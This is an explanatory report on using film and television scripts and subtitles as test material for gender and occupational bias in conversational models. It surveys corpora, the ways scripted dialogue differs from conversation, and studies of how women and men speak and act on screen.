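# Film and television scripts as test material for gender and occupational bias in conversational models

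## What a script-based bias test consists of

A script-based bias test uses dialogue from films or television series to check whether a language model treats or describes people differently according to their gender or job. This report focuses on conversational models, which produce the next turn in a dialogue. They include the small chatbots that researchers trained in the 2010s and current assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most published tests with film text, however, examined either BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, or classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "biased" and "neutral". BERT does not hold conversations, so its results can be applied to a chat assistant only after checking that the two behave alike.

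### Stereotype, bias and harm

A stereotype is an overgeneralised belief about a social group. Singh, Roy and colleagues (2022), who marked biased lines in film scripts for their *Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset*, explain that "Some white men can not dance" is a fact, but becomes a stereotype without the word "some". Stereotypes can also be positive. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Rethinking Research on Stereotypes*, give the example "Asians are good at math" and point out that such praise works against any member of the group who is bad at mathematics.

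"Bias" has two senses in this field. Bias in a model is a systematic difference in how it treats or describes people by group. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer from Film Data* (Bertsch, Oh and colleagues, 2022) counts as bias anything that may lead to such a difference, "regardless of whether that difference causes harm". Bias in a line of dialogue, which Singh and colleagues looked for, is a prejudiced statement about a group. One can occur without the other. For example, a character may insult nurses while the model that continues the scene treats nurses and surgeons alike.

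Occupational bias includes treating people in a stereotyped way because of their job, such as showing contempt for nurses, and linking jobs to one gender, such as assuming that a nurse must be a woman.

Researchers also distinguish representational harm from allocative harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes the first as producing denigrating or stereotypical representations of a group, and the second as distributing resources, opportunities and burdens inequitably. A chatbot causes representational harm if all its fictional surgeons are men, and allocative harm if a hospital uses it to screen applicants for surgical posts and it ranks women lower. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. The research it cites for this link is psychology done on people, so the link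 needs separate evidence in models before a test of portrayal can also serve as a test of hiring.

A script-based test records a model's stereotyping outputs but doesn't measure the harm they can cause. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs with them, and the effects in the world. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and one effect is that someone passes the salt. On their account, a stereotyping output is an act, and the harm is its effect, which is to further entrench a social hierarchy.

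### One scene in two formats

A screenplay is the written script of a film or episode. This invented scene follows the usual layout:

```
INT. HOSPITAL CORRIDOR - NIGHT

DR. HALE, 50s, a surgeon, signs a chart. TOM, 30s,
a nurse, runs up to her.

                    TOM
          Bed nine is bleeding again.
          I think it's the spleen.

                    DR. HALE
               (still writing)
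          Nurses don't think. They fetch.

                    TOM
          Then what do I fetch?

                    DR. HALE
          My gloves. It's the spleen.


CUT TO:
```

Singh and colleagues list six elements of a screenplay, all of which occur here. The scene heading starts with INT. for an interior or EXT. for an exterior, and gives the place and time. The action lines describe what happens. The character's name appears in capitals above each piece of dialogue. The parenthetical, "(still writing)", describes how the actor should play the line, and the transition, "CUT TO:", marks the change to the next scene.

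Hale's first line is a stereotype about an occupation, even under the strict definition that Corvi and colleagues propose. It requires a speaker to treat the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and to treat the trait in question as a mark of genuine membership. Hale treats nurses as all the same and unlike surgeons, and she treats a nurse who thinks as not much of a nurse. In her last line, she adopts Tom's diagnosis. Someone who reads only the second line will see prejudice, but may see a joke at Hale's expense after reading all four.

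A subtitle file contains the timed text of what the audience hears. In that format the scene comes down to this:

```
412
00:38:07,200 --> 00:38:09,900
Bed nine is bleeding again.
I think it's the spleen.

413
00:38:10,100 --> 00:38:12,000
Nurses don't think. They fetch.

414
00:38:12,300 --> 00:38:13,500
Then what do I fetch?

415
00:38:13,900 --> 00:38:15,800
My gloves. It's the spleen.
```

The subtitle file omits the corridor, the names, the ages and the pen that Hale does not put down. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (2023) notes that subtitle collections also lack intonation, gesture and gaze. A careful reader can work out that one of the speakers is a nurse, but nothing in the file shows that the nurse is a man and the surgeon is a woman. A person or program that labels the speakers' genders by guessing from their jobs will probably get both wrong,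 which would put the stereotype into the test data.

A script of the same film can restore some of the lost information. *Automatic Construction of Discourse Corpora for Dialogue Translation* (2016) describes a method that matches each utterance in a script with the corresponding subtitle lines, then copies the speaker names and dialogue boundaries to the subtitles.

### Where the text comes from

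Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011) built the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus for *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, a study of whether film characters echo each other's small words, such as articles and prepositions. They gathered scripts from several websites, matched the characters to IMDb, the online film database, and took each matched character's gender from the "actor" or "actress" credit. They report gender labels for about 3,000 of some 9,000 characters. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, lists 3,774 of 9,035, so most characters have no gender label by either count.

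Researchers have copied the Internet Movie Script Database (IMSDb), a public website, at different dates. UC Santa Cruz's *Film Corpus 1.0* is a copy from May 2010, and Sketch Engine's *Film corpus of movie scripts* is a larger, undated copy. Gorinski and Lapata introduced ScriptBase in 2015 for research on summarising films. It includes screenplays that software divided into their elements. Saxena and Keller (2024) criticised this step because extracting a script's text removes most of the spacing that its layout depends on, which makes speech, names and description hard to tell apart. For their collection, *MovieSum*, they took scripts from several websites and corrected the format of each one by hand.

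Television transcripts usually come from websites where fans contribute them. For *SummScreen*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2021) used two such sites, ForeverDreaming and TV MegaSite, and kept only transcripts with more than 100 lines labelled with a speaker's name. They regarded the others as "essentially subtitles". In *TVSHOWGUESS*, Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) found that speaker labels in transcripts of series such as *Friends* and *The Office* mix nicknames, first names and surnames for the same character, so a computer program may count one speaker as three.

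OpenSubtitles is by far the largest collection. It consists of files that users upload to OpenSubtitles.org. Bertsch and colleagues report that these files often omit the speaker's name and do not give their gender. They used the edition by Lison and Tiedemann (2016), which has 2.6 billion sentences in 60 languages. Tiedemann and Luo (2026) have since published a newer edition, *OpenSubtitles2024*.

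| Collection | Size | Speaker information | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell Movie-Dialogs | 617 films, 220,579 exchanges | Names; gender for a minority | Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee |
| IMSDb, 2010 copy | 862 scripts, 664,000 lines of dialogue | Names, as in the scripts | UC Santa Cruz |
| IMSDb, undated copy | 1,068 scripts, 21 million words | Names, as in the scripts | Sketch Engine |
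| ScriptBase | 917 formatted screenplays and 359 more films, up to 2013 | Names, where the software found them | Saxena and Keller |
| MovieSum | 2,200 screenplays, 1930 to 2023 | Names, checked by hand; an IMDb number for each film | Saxena and Keller |
| ForeverDreaming transcripts | 4,348 episodes of 88 shows | Names | Chen and colleagues |
| TV MegaSite transcripts | 22,503 episodes of 10 soap operas | Names | Chen and colleagues |
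| OpenSubtitles, newest edition | 7.7 million files, 92 languages and variants | No gender, often no names | Tiedemann and Luo |

The collections overlap. MovieSum, for instance, includes every formatted film in ScriptBase. Two studies that use different collections may therefore share many scripts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why researchers chose scripts

Film dialogue was already used to build chatbots. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) lists it among the possible training data, partly because films cover many topics, settings and relationships. According to Bertsch and colleagues, scripts are practical because their writers imitate natural talk, and because they are easy to collect and cost much less than transcribing real conversations. *The TV and Movie corpora* (2019) contain 325 million words of television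 and 200 million words of film, compared with 10 million words of conversation in the British National Corpus, a standard sample of British English.

Scripts also offer long conversations with named speakers. An episode in the collection of Chen and colleagues has on average about 330 speeches with a name attached, so a researcher can give a model a lot of dialogue before it has to respond. Researchers can use the names to look up who is speaking, and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee call film scripts especially convenient because facts such as gender are fairly easy to obtain. Because film has a long history, Bertsch and colleagues could also train a separate copy of BERT on the subtitles of each decade from the 1910s to the 2010s.

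StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used bias tests, use sentences that online workers wrote for the purpose. Reviewers have since found many faulty items; Shejole and Bhattacharyya mention "Norwegian salmon" appearing where a social group should be. Screenwriters, by contrast, did not write their dialogue to test for bias. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee argue that because fictional characters have no minds of their own, a pattern in how they speak to women and men must come from the writers, who are mostly unaware of it. In their corpus, characters echoed female characters' use of articles (such as "a" and "the") more than male characters', a result they call preliminary.

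Scripts have drawbacks as test material. A writer may use a stereotype as satire or to draw attention to a problem, and Bertsch and colleagues expect a model trained on the script to miss that intention. Biased lines are also rare, making up about one in forty sentences in the scripts that Singh and colleagues labelled. Film dialogue is more polished than everyday speech, which limits what researchers can conclude about ordinary users.

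### From text to interpretation

A full test starts with the text and proceeds to character labels, line labels, test items, a score and an interpretation. Some studies skip a step. An error in an early step affects every step after it.

By choosing the text, the researcher also chooses the period, genres and cast. The text may be contaminated, meaning that it appears in a model's training data, and a model that has memorised a famous scene may reproduce the next line. Character labels record each fictional speaker's gender, occupation or other attributes, such as that Hale is a woman and a surgeon and Tom is a man and a nurse. Line labels record whether a particular line is judged biased, stereotyped or neutral. "Nurses don't think" is easy to label on its own but harder to label alongside Hale's last line.

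Researchers turn this material into test items that a model can respond to. One common design, the swap test, compares a model's behaviour on two texts that differ only in the group mentioned. If each text is a single sentence, the two are called a minimal pair. In the hospital scene, a researcher could change "her" to "him" in the action lines, ask a model for a fifth line of dialogue for each version, and compare the answers. This swap is not possible in the subtitle version because no words in it indicate either speaker's gender.

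Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, worked out how to score a swap test on conversational models, using Twitter messages instead of film. In one of their examples a chatbot received a remark that someone had a cute laugh and smile. With "he" in the remark, the reply was wholly friendly. With "she", it was "She cute but she is also kinda evil." To get from such anecdotes to a measurement, they call the model D, the two versions of a context C_A and C_B, and the scoring rule M, which turns a reply into a number. The model is fair, by that rule, when

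E[M(D(C_A))] = E[M(D(C_B))]

where E stands for the average over all contexts. They ran 300,000 pairs and called a model unfair if a gap as large as the one they saw would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. One of their two chatbots gave offensive replies to 36.8% of the male versions and 40.1% of the female ones. It also used more family words in reply to the female versions, 0.035 per reply against 0.022, while the difference in career words was small enough to be chance.

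Those chatbots were tiny by present standards, and their results are now only of historical interest. The definition is still useful but has two weaknesses. It compares averages, so a model that is harsher to women in half of the contexts and harsher to men by the same amount in the other half would pass. It also depends on M, which here is partly a program for detecting offensive language, and that program makes mistakes.

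To interpret the results, a researcher needs a baseline distribution to compare with the model's output. Liu and colleagues used equality between the groups. Suppose a model continues a hundred scenes that feature a nurse of unstated gender, and writes "she" in ninety of them. That is forty more than equal shares would give. It matches the workforce in a country where 90% of nurses are women, and it is less skewed than the films if 95% of film nurses are women. Equal shares may be the right baseline for a system that writes job advertisements, and the workforce for one that describes hospitals as they are. Comparison with the film corpus shows only whether the model exaggerates the pattern in its source.

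## How scripted dialogue differs from ordinary conversation

Linguists have long compared film and television dialogue with real conversation, often to find out whether learners of English can safely learn from it. Their results also show how far a bias test that uses film text applies to ordinary users. Scripted dialogue is close to conversation in vocabulary and grammar, but differs more in how speakers respond to each other and what they talk about.

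### Vocabulary and grammar

Quaglio (2009) compared nearly 100 linguistic features of the sitcom *Friends* with those of natural conversation. *Television dialogue and natural conversation*, Quaglio's earlier chapter on the same series, found that the sitcom shared the core features of face-to-face talk but differed in its use of emotional language and vague language such as "kind of".

Both Quaglio and the Italian linguist Pierfranca Forchini used multi-dimensional analysis, in which software counts many grammatical features in each text, such as pronouns, contractions and questions. A statistical procedure then groups the features that tend to occur together, and each group becomes a scale. The most important scale runs from dense information at the low end to personal, interactive talk at the high end. In *Movie language revisited* (2012), Forchini compared a collection of American films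 with recorded American conversation and concluded that the two do not differ significantly.

That conclusion may not apply to every kind of scene. Forchini (2018), in *The Applicability of Movies in Legal Language Teaching*, compared the trial scenes of ten films with transcripts of famous real trials. Films as a whole scored 35.31 on the main scale, film trials 12.5 and real trials 19.15. Forchini stresses the similarity between film trials and real trials, but the film trials are also much less conversational than films in general. Many tests of occupational bias need scenes at work, so findings about film talk as a whole may not describe their material.

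Levshina's *Online film subtitles as a corpus* compares how often each word occurs in the subtitles of 23 English-language films and in samples of other kinds of English. Word frequencies in the subtitles correlated at 0.947 with British conversation and 0.927 with American conversation, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations with newspapers were only 0.635 and 0.693. Very common words such as "you" and "the" strongly influence these figures. For three-word sequences, the correlation with conversation fell to about 0.69. Some of that fall is noise, since most three-word sequences are rare, and even original and translated English subtitles correlated with each other at 0.78 at most. The correlation with fiction for these sequences was much lower, at about 0.45 or less.

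Davies (2021), in *The TV and Movies corpora*, found that film and television subtitles resemble British conversation in vocabulary and grammar. Davies also cites experiments in which word counts from subtitles were better than counts from real conversation at predicting how readily people recognise a word. In some respects subtitles are more informal than recorded speech. For example, according to the website for *COCA*, a large collection of American English, passive verbs are rarer in its film and television subtitles than in the spoken part of the British National Corpus.

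Anyone who repeats such counts on raw subtitle files must first remove duplicates. Davies found 137 versions of the subtitles for the first *Lord of the Rings* film. Removing duplicates cut the full set of film subtitles from 768 million words to 188 million.

### What the speakers do

Listeners usually murmur "mm-hm" or "yeah" to show that they are following. Linguists call these responses backchannels, and they are much rarer on screen. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* compares subtitles with unscripted talk in eight languages. An initial search for words that give feedback, including backchannels, agreement, disagreement and requests to explain, found them in 40–50% of unscripted utterances and 10–20% of subtitle utterances.

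The researchers then trained a version of BERT to recognise backchannels in context. It detected fewer of them in subtitles than in conversation in seven of the eight languages. Norwegian was the exception, partly because the program missed some spellings of "hmm".

| Feature | Scripted | Unscripted | Material | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "my" and similar words, per 1,000 words | 47.4 | 35.0 | Film trials and real trials | Forchini |
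| "You" and "your", per 1,000 words | 48.3 | 39.3 | Film trials and real trials | Forchini |
| Contractions, per 1,000 words | 17.3 | 23.0 | Film trials and real trials | Forchini |
| Particles such as "now", per 1,000 words | 2.9 | 6.0 | Film trials and real trials | Forchini |
| Backchannels, share of English utterances | 3.7% | 10.8% | Subtitles and unscripted talk | *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* |

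When film characters do give feedback, it is more often negative than in ordinary conversation. The researchers suggest this is because confrontations help tell a story. An utterance of one or two words is usually feedback in conversation, but in subtitles it is often a command such as "listen", a polite word such as "please", or a form of address such as "dad" or "mom". Film text may therefore contain more gendered words for a swap test to exchange than a telephone call would.

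Film and television subtitles contain few backchannels, but subtitlers' omissions seem to explain little of the shortage. In a small check of the film *Enola Holmes* and an episode of *White Collar*, researchers heard 16 spoken backchannels and found 15 of them in the subtitles. They also counted 106 smiles, nods and head shakes, which subtitles cannot show.

Bruti (2019) notes that subtitlers make turns more uniform, with little overlap, and drop many of the marks of unplanned speech that the film's dialogue imitates. They also shorten the dialogue, and may replace "have the feeling" with "feel", for instance. Levshina cites a Woody Allen film whose Spanish subtitles left out as much as 40% of the speech. A screenplay avoids these cuts, but screenwriters rarely include stuttering or repeated words.

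Levshina also found that subtitles are more emotional, less vague and less narrative than conversation, in line with earlier work by Mittmann, Quaglio and Bednarek on television and film. "Less narrative" means that the characters spend less time telling each other what happened to them, perhaps because a film can show the event instead. Forchini's film trials were also slightly less narrative than the real ones. Real trials fell on the narrative side of the relevant scale and film trials just on the other side.

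### How invented speakers echo each other

Real speakers pick up each other's small words without noticing. In one experiment, shopkeepers who heard the question "At what time does your shop close?" were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "Five o'clock". One theory is that the habit helps to win the other person's approval. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee wanted to know whether film characters do the same, since any such benefit would go to the characters and not to the writers who produce their lines. For a pair of characters A and B and a family of words t, such as articles, they calculated

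P(B's reply contains t, given that A's line contains t) − P(B's reply contains t)

where P is a probability. Suppose that Tom, the nurse in the hospital scene, uses an article in 50% of all his replies to Dr. Hale, but in 56% of his replies to lines in which she used one. The score for the pair is then 0.06.

The average score was above zero for all nine families of words the researchers examined, which also included pronouns, prepositions and negations. The effect was weaker than among Twitter users in every family, but the families with the strongest echo on Twitter were mostly the strongest in films too. The echo was weaker when the researchers compared lines further apart, such as the first and fourth, so a shared topic cannot fully explain it.

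Screenwriters therefore reproduce at least one habit of real conversation that few of them know about. This makes it more plausible that they also reproduce unconscious expectations about women and men. The evidence on gender is thinner, though. Characters echoed women's use of articles ("a", "the") more than men's, but the pattern varied between families of words. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee warn that the roles scripts usually give women and men may be the cause.

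### Depicting and endorsing a stereotype

A real nurse tells a surgeon that a patient is bleeding to inform the surgeon, but a nurse in a film says it to inform the audience. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee write that dialogue must, among other things, advance the plot, reveal character and make jokes as funny as possible. Hale's line "Nurses don't think. They fetch" does all three by showing her contempt for nurses, setting up Tom's reply and preparing for the moment when she adopts his diagnosis.

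Stereotypes are useful to writers because audiences recognise them at once. *Archer and Friends* (Moreno-Ortiz, 2024) describes a study which found that the animated sitcoms *Family Guy* and *American Dad* exaggerate familiar ways of talking to make a character's gender or sexuality obvious and funny. Because the number of stereotypes in a script depends partly on how well they work as drama or comedy, it is a poor estimate of how often people express them in daily life.

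A script depicts a stereotype when a character expresses it or acts on it, and endorses the stereotype when it presents the stereotype as true or acceptable. Villains are the simplest case of depiction without endorsement, since a writer can make them prejudiced so that the audience dislikes them. Satire is harder to recognise. The hero of the animated spy series *Archer* is a vain womaniser, and Moreno-Ortiz interprets his behaviour as an exaggeration that criticises toxic masculinity. Archer's colleague Lana Kane is the more competent agent and often takes over missions after his blunders. A reader who sees only Archer's lines would miss this contrast.

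Moreno-Ortiz also reports on a study of the sitcom *Third Rock from the Sun*, which found 80 instances of stereotypes about women. Its author concluded that the show's writers used them deliberately for humour, but that the stereotypes still conveyed negative attitudes towards women.

A script can also reinforce a stereotype without any prejudiced lines. Moreno-Ortiz describes the women in *Friends* as independent and career-focused, but more emotional and more concerned with relationships than the men, and concludes that the series mostly follows traditional gender roles. A search for biased lines would probably find more in *Archer* than in *Friends*, although by this account *Archer* is the more critical of the two. These judgements require knowing a series' plot and tone, which makes them difficult for annotators who label one line at a time.

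### A survey of film characters

In *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the attitudes of whole characters instead of single lines. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer survey questions on behalf of 734 lead characters from 160 American films released between 1990 and 2019.

One study collected each character's dialogue and descriptions of the character's actions from the MovieSum screenplays, averaging 180 lines and 133 descriptions per character. A language model read this material as a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist, and wrote five observations in each role. GPT-5-mini then used the 15 observations to predict how the character would respond to three statements from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. The statements are that men should have more right to a job than women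 when jobs are scarce, that men make better political leaders than women, and that university is more important for boys than for girls.

The female characters disagreed more strongly than the male characters with all three. Chi and colleagues report t values of 11.17 for jobs, 15.64 for leaders and 14.81 for university. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and in samples of this size a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. If the answers vary about as much among the women as among the men, these values correspond to large gaps of roughly 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2 standard deviations.

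Chi and colleagues also conclude that films exaggerate the gender gap. In their graphs, real American women and men gave fairly similar answers that changed little from decade to decade, while the characters' answers were further apart and less stable. But they report no statistical test of whether the gap is wider among characters. Their supporting tests compare the average answers of characters and real respondents, which can differ without the gap between women and men being any wider. On the five-point scales, characters were more egalitarian than real respondents by 0.77 points on the question about leaders and 1.21 points on university, but less egalitarian by 1.57 points on jobs. Chi and colleagues do not explain why the jobs result went the other way. The changes in characters' answers between decades may be partly noise, since each decade has only about 80 female characters.

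The paper's most ambitious claim is that gender "emerges from behavior, not labels". The instructions did not state the character's gender, but they included the character's name, which usually reveals it. The observations can reveal it too. The only example the paper prints describes a character who exercises authority "in male-dominated settings", which suggests a woman. Given a name and the film's year, GPT-5-mini may even recognise a famous character and draw on what it has learned about the film elsewhere.

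The wording of the task makes the problem worse by encouraging the model to rely on stereotypes about who holds which opinions. GPT-5-mini had to describe the kind of person who would choose each answer, consider why the character might choose it, and then predict the answer with "fast, intuitive" thinking. The gap may therefore come from the films, from GPT-5-mini's assumptions about women and men, or from both.

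Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these causes. They suggest testing the model with only the basic facts about a character, without the observations. If the gap stayed the same, the films would not be needed to explain it. Researchers could also run a swap test, giving GPT-5-mini the observations about Hale twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's, after removing every other clue to her gender. If the answers changed with the name, the label would explain at least part of the gap.

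The characters are also not independent, because several come from each film and share its writers. Chi and colleagues say their tests probably understate the uncertainty for this reason. This is a smaller problem than the prompt. Even if the 734 characters counted as only 160 independent ones, one for each film, the t values would fall by about half, to between 5 and 7, and would still be far too large to be due to chance.

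The study therefore shows that GPT-5-mini attributes very different attitudes to male and female film characters, but not that screenwriters wrote those attitudes into the scripts. If the model supplied most of the difference, the study is in effect a bias test of GPT-5-mini that uses film characters as test items.

### Effects on a bias score

Film style affects absolute rates the most. Suppose a conversational model gives a hostile reply to 20% of film scenes. That figure would probably overstate how often the model is hostile in everyday use, because film characters quarrel a lot and a model that continues a quarrel will often write something hostile.

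A swap test is less vulnerable to the effects of dramatic style because both versions of a scene contain the same quarrel. If the model is harsher when the nurse is a woman, style alone cannot explain the difference, though it may still affect its size. For example, a model that treats women worse only during arguments would show a larger gap in film scenes than in requests for help with a spreadsheet.

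Comparing lines from different scenes is riskier than comparing lines within one scene. If the women in a collection speak mostly in romances and the men mostly in action films, a model may respond differently because of the genre, and this will show up in the score as gender bias. Researchers can reduce the error by comparing women and men within the same genre or, better, within the same scene.

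Other errors come from what film dialogue leaves out. People who describe their day often mention someone who is not present, such as a doctor they saw that morning. A model that replies has to choose "he", "she" or "they" for the doctor, so these stories are useful for testing occupational bias. Film dialogue probably contains fewer of them because it has less narrative talk. It is also less vague than ordinary conversation, which may add stereotypes. A writer who cuts qualifying words to sharpen a line turns "Some nurses don't really think" into the stronger claim "Nurses don't think".

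Training on film dialogue also changes how a model talks. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* compares conversations generated by copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on different kinds of dialogue. In English, backchannels made up 2.8% of the utterances from the copy trained on subtitles and 13.0% of those from the copy trained on unscripted talk. If a model's bias score rises after training on films, some of the rise may come from this change in style. A fairer comparison would use a second copy trained on the same films with the stereotyped lines removed.

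Conclusions about films do not depend on whether the dialogue resembles real conversation. For example, a researcher can measure what share of film nurses are women, or check whether a model exaggerates that share.

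## Who speaks and who holds which job on screen

Male characters outnumber female characters by about two to one in film scripts, and the ratio is about the same for lines of dialogue and actions. Men also hold most of the jobs. These imbalances limit how much test material researchers can find for each kind of speaker, and are one possible baseline for judging a model's output.

### Who talks to whom

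In *You Talkin' to Me?*, Khan, Griffiths and colleagues (2026) studied 38 screenplays from IMSDb for films released between 1972 and 2017. They took every script on the site that was a final draft or a post-production version, so that the text would match the finished film. Programs often cannot tell who is speaking to whom when three or more characters are present, so two psychology students read the scripts and noted the speaker and, where possible, the addressee of each line. They identified an addressee for about 4,600 lines and agreed on over 80% of their labels. The gender figures use only 2,532 of these lines, presumably because the program that guessed gender from first names could not classify the other characters.

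| Speaker and addressee | All scenes | Scenes with at least as many women as men |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 1,019 (40.2%) | 19 (1.6%) |
| Man to woman | 677 (26.7%) | 496 (41.2%) |
| Woman to man | 667 (26.3%) | 537 (44.6%) |
| Woman to woman | 169 (6.7%) | 153 (12.7%) |

Men speak 67% of all these lines and are addressed in 67%. If speakers chose their addressees without regard to gender, about 45% of lines would go from man to man and 11% from woman to woman. The actual figures are lower, at 40.2% and 6.7%, so women and men talk to each other more than chance would predict. This is partly because nobody talks to himself and a lone woman among men can only address men. Khan and colleagues conclude that men in films have a strong tendency to talk to other men, but man-to-man lines are common mainly because there are so many men.

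Schofield and Mehr (2016), in *Gender-Distinguishing Features in Film Dialogue*, counted pairs of characters instead of lines. In the 617 scripts of the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, they found 4,676 pairs who talk to each other at least once. Of these, 2,225 are pairs of men, slightly more than the roughly 2,099 expected from random pairing, and 374 are pairs of women, fewer than the expected 509 or so. The two studies' results differ for men, but both show that women talk to each other less than chance would predict. Pairs of women make up about 4% of pairs in action films, 10% in romances and 14% in horror.

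The second column of the table covers scenes that Khan and colleagues call "female-dominant", although the women need only equal the men in number. Man-to-man speech almost disappears from these scenes, largely because the definition includes scenes with only one man, such as those with one man and one woman or one man and two women.

By Khan and colleagues' own count, 649 of the 1,205 lines in these scenes (54%) are addressed to women, which contradicts their claim that even here women do not become the main targets of speech. They are right that women in these scenes address men more often than other women (537 times versus 153). Some of that difference must come from scenes with only one woman, which the study does not separate from the rest.

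In 166 scenes from 27 films, men addressed women 677 times and women addressed men 667 times. In 107 of those scenes, neither sex spoke more than about two-thirds of the lines exchanged between women and men. This balance is unsurprising because people take turns in conversation, and it does not mean that the speakers have equal power. In the hospital scene, Tom and Dr. Hale speak two lines each, and she insults his profession in one of hers.

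A few films are lopsided. In *Wild Hogs*, men spoke all the cross-gender lines, while in *Red Riding Hood* they spoke an average of only a quarter per scene. Khan and colleagues suggest that genre is the reason but do not test this. With an average of six mixed scenes per film, chance could produce some of these cases.

Khan and colleagues also looked at who speaks next after a line, using 423 line-to-line transitions in 27 scenes with at least four speakers. After a line between a man and a woman, the addressee answered the speaker directly 66.0% of the time, compared with 50.5% after a line between two people of the same gender. A third character joined in and addressed the first speaker after 7.9% of mixed-gender lines and 15.9% of same-gender lines. The researchers infer that talk among men draws in other characters, which keeps men at the centre of the conversation. When they added scenes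 with three speakers, the difference in direct replies remained, but the difference in third characters joining in was no longer statistically significant. They point out that a three-person scene has only one other character who could join.

Because the scripts have far fewer lines between women than between men, a bias test that weights every line equally will count man-to-man talk six times as much as woman-to-woman talk in its average. Separate scores for each kind of pair would avoid this, but the samples may be too small. Suppose a model replies with hostility to 20% of the 169 woman-to-woman lines. The margin of error would be about six percentage points in either direction if the lines were independent, but lines from the same scene resemble each other, so the actual margin would be wider.

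### What women and men say

Schofield and Mehr also tested whether a program could predict a character's gender from the dialogue alone. They selected 552 women and 552 men, with equal numbers from each film, so that guessing would be right half the time. Each character had at least ten utterances and 100 words. Their best program, which counted words and short phrases, correctly identified the gender of 73.6% of the characters in films left out of its training data. Using only the length of words and lines and the variety of vocabulary, the accuracy was 55.2%.

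Male characters swore more, and female characters used more greetings and more words such as "please", "so" and "really". Men also said "she" and "her" more often than women did, and "he" and "him" less often. "Feel" and "you love" were more common in conversations between a woman and a man than in other conversations. These differences may reflect plots as much as ways of speaking, since films often pair a woman with a man for a love story.

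The speakers' genders were much harder to identify from a single conversation. Schofield and Mehr used their programs to classify the two speakers as both men, both women or one of each. The programs were right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

In a swap test on a short exchange, a researcher can usually change a character's name without leaving many other clues to gender. Swapping the name on a character's lines from a whole film is riskier, because a woman's name may then appear above dialogue that resembles a typical man's, and the model might respond to the mismatch instead of the gender. Current language models can probably detect more clues to gender than the simple programs in this study.

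### What women and men do

The verbs in a script suggest who is in charge. In *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to rate about 2,000 verbs for agency and 1,700 for power. A verb implies high agency if the person who performs it seems decisive and able to drive their own story, so "waits" scores low. It implies power if that person has authority over the person or group acted on. Saying that someone "demands" mercy from a tribunal implies power over it, while saying that they "implore" it for mercy does not. The workers saw each verb with placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that names could not suggest a gender.

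Three workers rated each verb. Any two of them gave the same rating only 56% of the time for power and 51% for agency. Contradictions, in which one worker chose the highest rating and another the lowest, were rarer, at 4% for power and 6% for agency.

Sap and colleagues then applied the ratings to 772 ScriptBase scripts with about 21,000 characters and calculated how the odds that a character was a woman varied with each measure, after allowing for how much the character spoke. Their coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in high-agency verbs in the action lines lowered those odds by about 61%. The same increase in verbs of power lowered them by 37%, while more low-agency verbs raised them by 32%. The dialogue showed the same pattern, with male characters giving more orders and female characters hedging and agreeing more.

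The workers rated verbs in isolation, so "waits" gets the same score whether a heroine is waiting in ambush or for a rescuer. The scores are more useful for comparing thousands of characters than for judging one.

The study's results also cast doubt on using the Bechdel test to choose more balanced scripts. A film passes the test if it has two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man. An online database lists 42% of the films in the study as failing. Films in which women's dialogue contained more high-agency verbs were less likely to pass. Sap and colleagues suggest this may be because women who speak this way often appear in settings dominated by men. Keeping only films that pass could therefore exclude some of the most assertive female speakers.

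In *Boys don't cry (or kiss or dance)*, Martinez, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2022) examined which actions scripts give to women and men. They collected 1.2 million sentences from the action lines of 912 scripts in a collection that Sap and colleagues had also used. A program picked out the actions in a sample of sentences, and online workers marked the agent who performs each action and the patient who undergoes it. The researchers kept 9,613 of these sentences and used most of them to train a version of BERT to label the rest. The model scored 89.8 out of 100 for finding agents and 73.0 for finding patients.

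Martinez and colleagues counted 479,136 male agents (characters who act) and 227,196 female ones, and report that men have more agency. But male patients (characters who are acted on) also outnumbered female patients, by 284,757 to 144,890. Women make up 32.2% of the agents identified as male or female and 33.7% of the patients, so the gap in the raw counts comes almost entirely from the scripts having more men.

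Individual actions differ far more. Martinez and colleagues found 378 actions whose frequency depended on the gender of the character performing them, and 60 whose frequency depended on the gender of the character receiving them. Men were less likely than women to cry, sob, giggle or snuggle, and the coefficient for crying corresponds to a reduction of a little under two-thirds. Characters looked at, gawked at and kidnapped women more often than men, but shot men more often. Men rarely kissed, hugged or danced with each other.

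Only 23 actions still showed a difference in an analysis that allowed for the year of release, and some of those results are implausible. The coefficient for men looking at someone is 73.62 on a logarithmic scale, which as an ordinary ratio would be a factor of about 10³². The list of actions is therefore more informative than their effect sizes.

Across these studies, women's share stays close to a third:

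| Unit | Women's share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in 617 scripts | 33.1% | Schofield and Mehr |
| Characters in 772 scripts | 34.6% | Sap and colleagues |
| Speakers of lines in 38 scripts | 33.0% | Khan and colleagues |
| Addressees of the same lines | 33.4% | Khan and colleagues |
| Agents of actions in 912 scripts | 32.2% | Martinez and colleagues |
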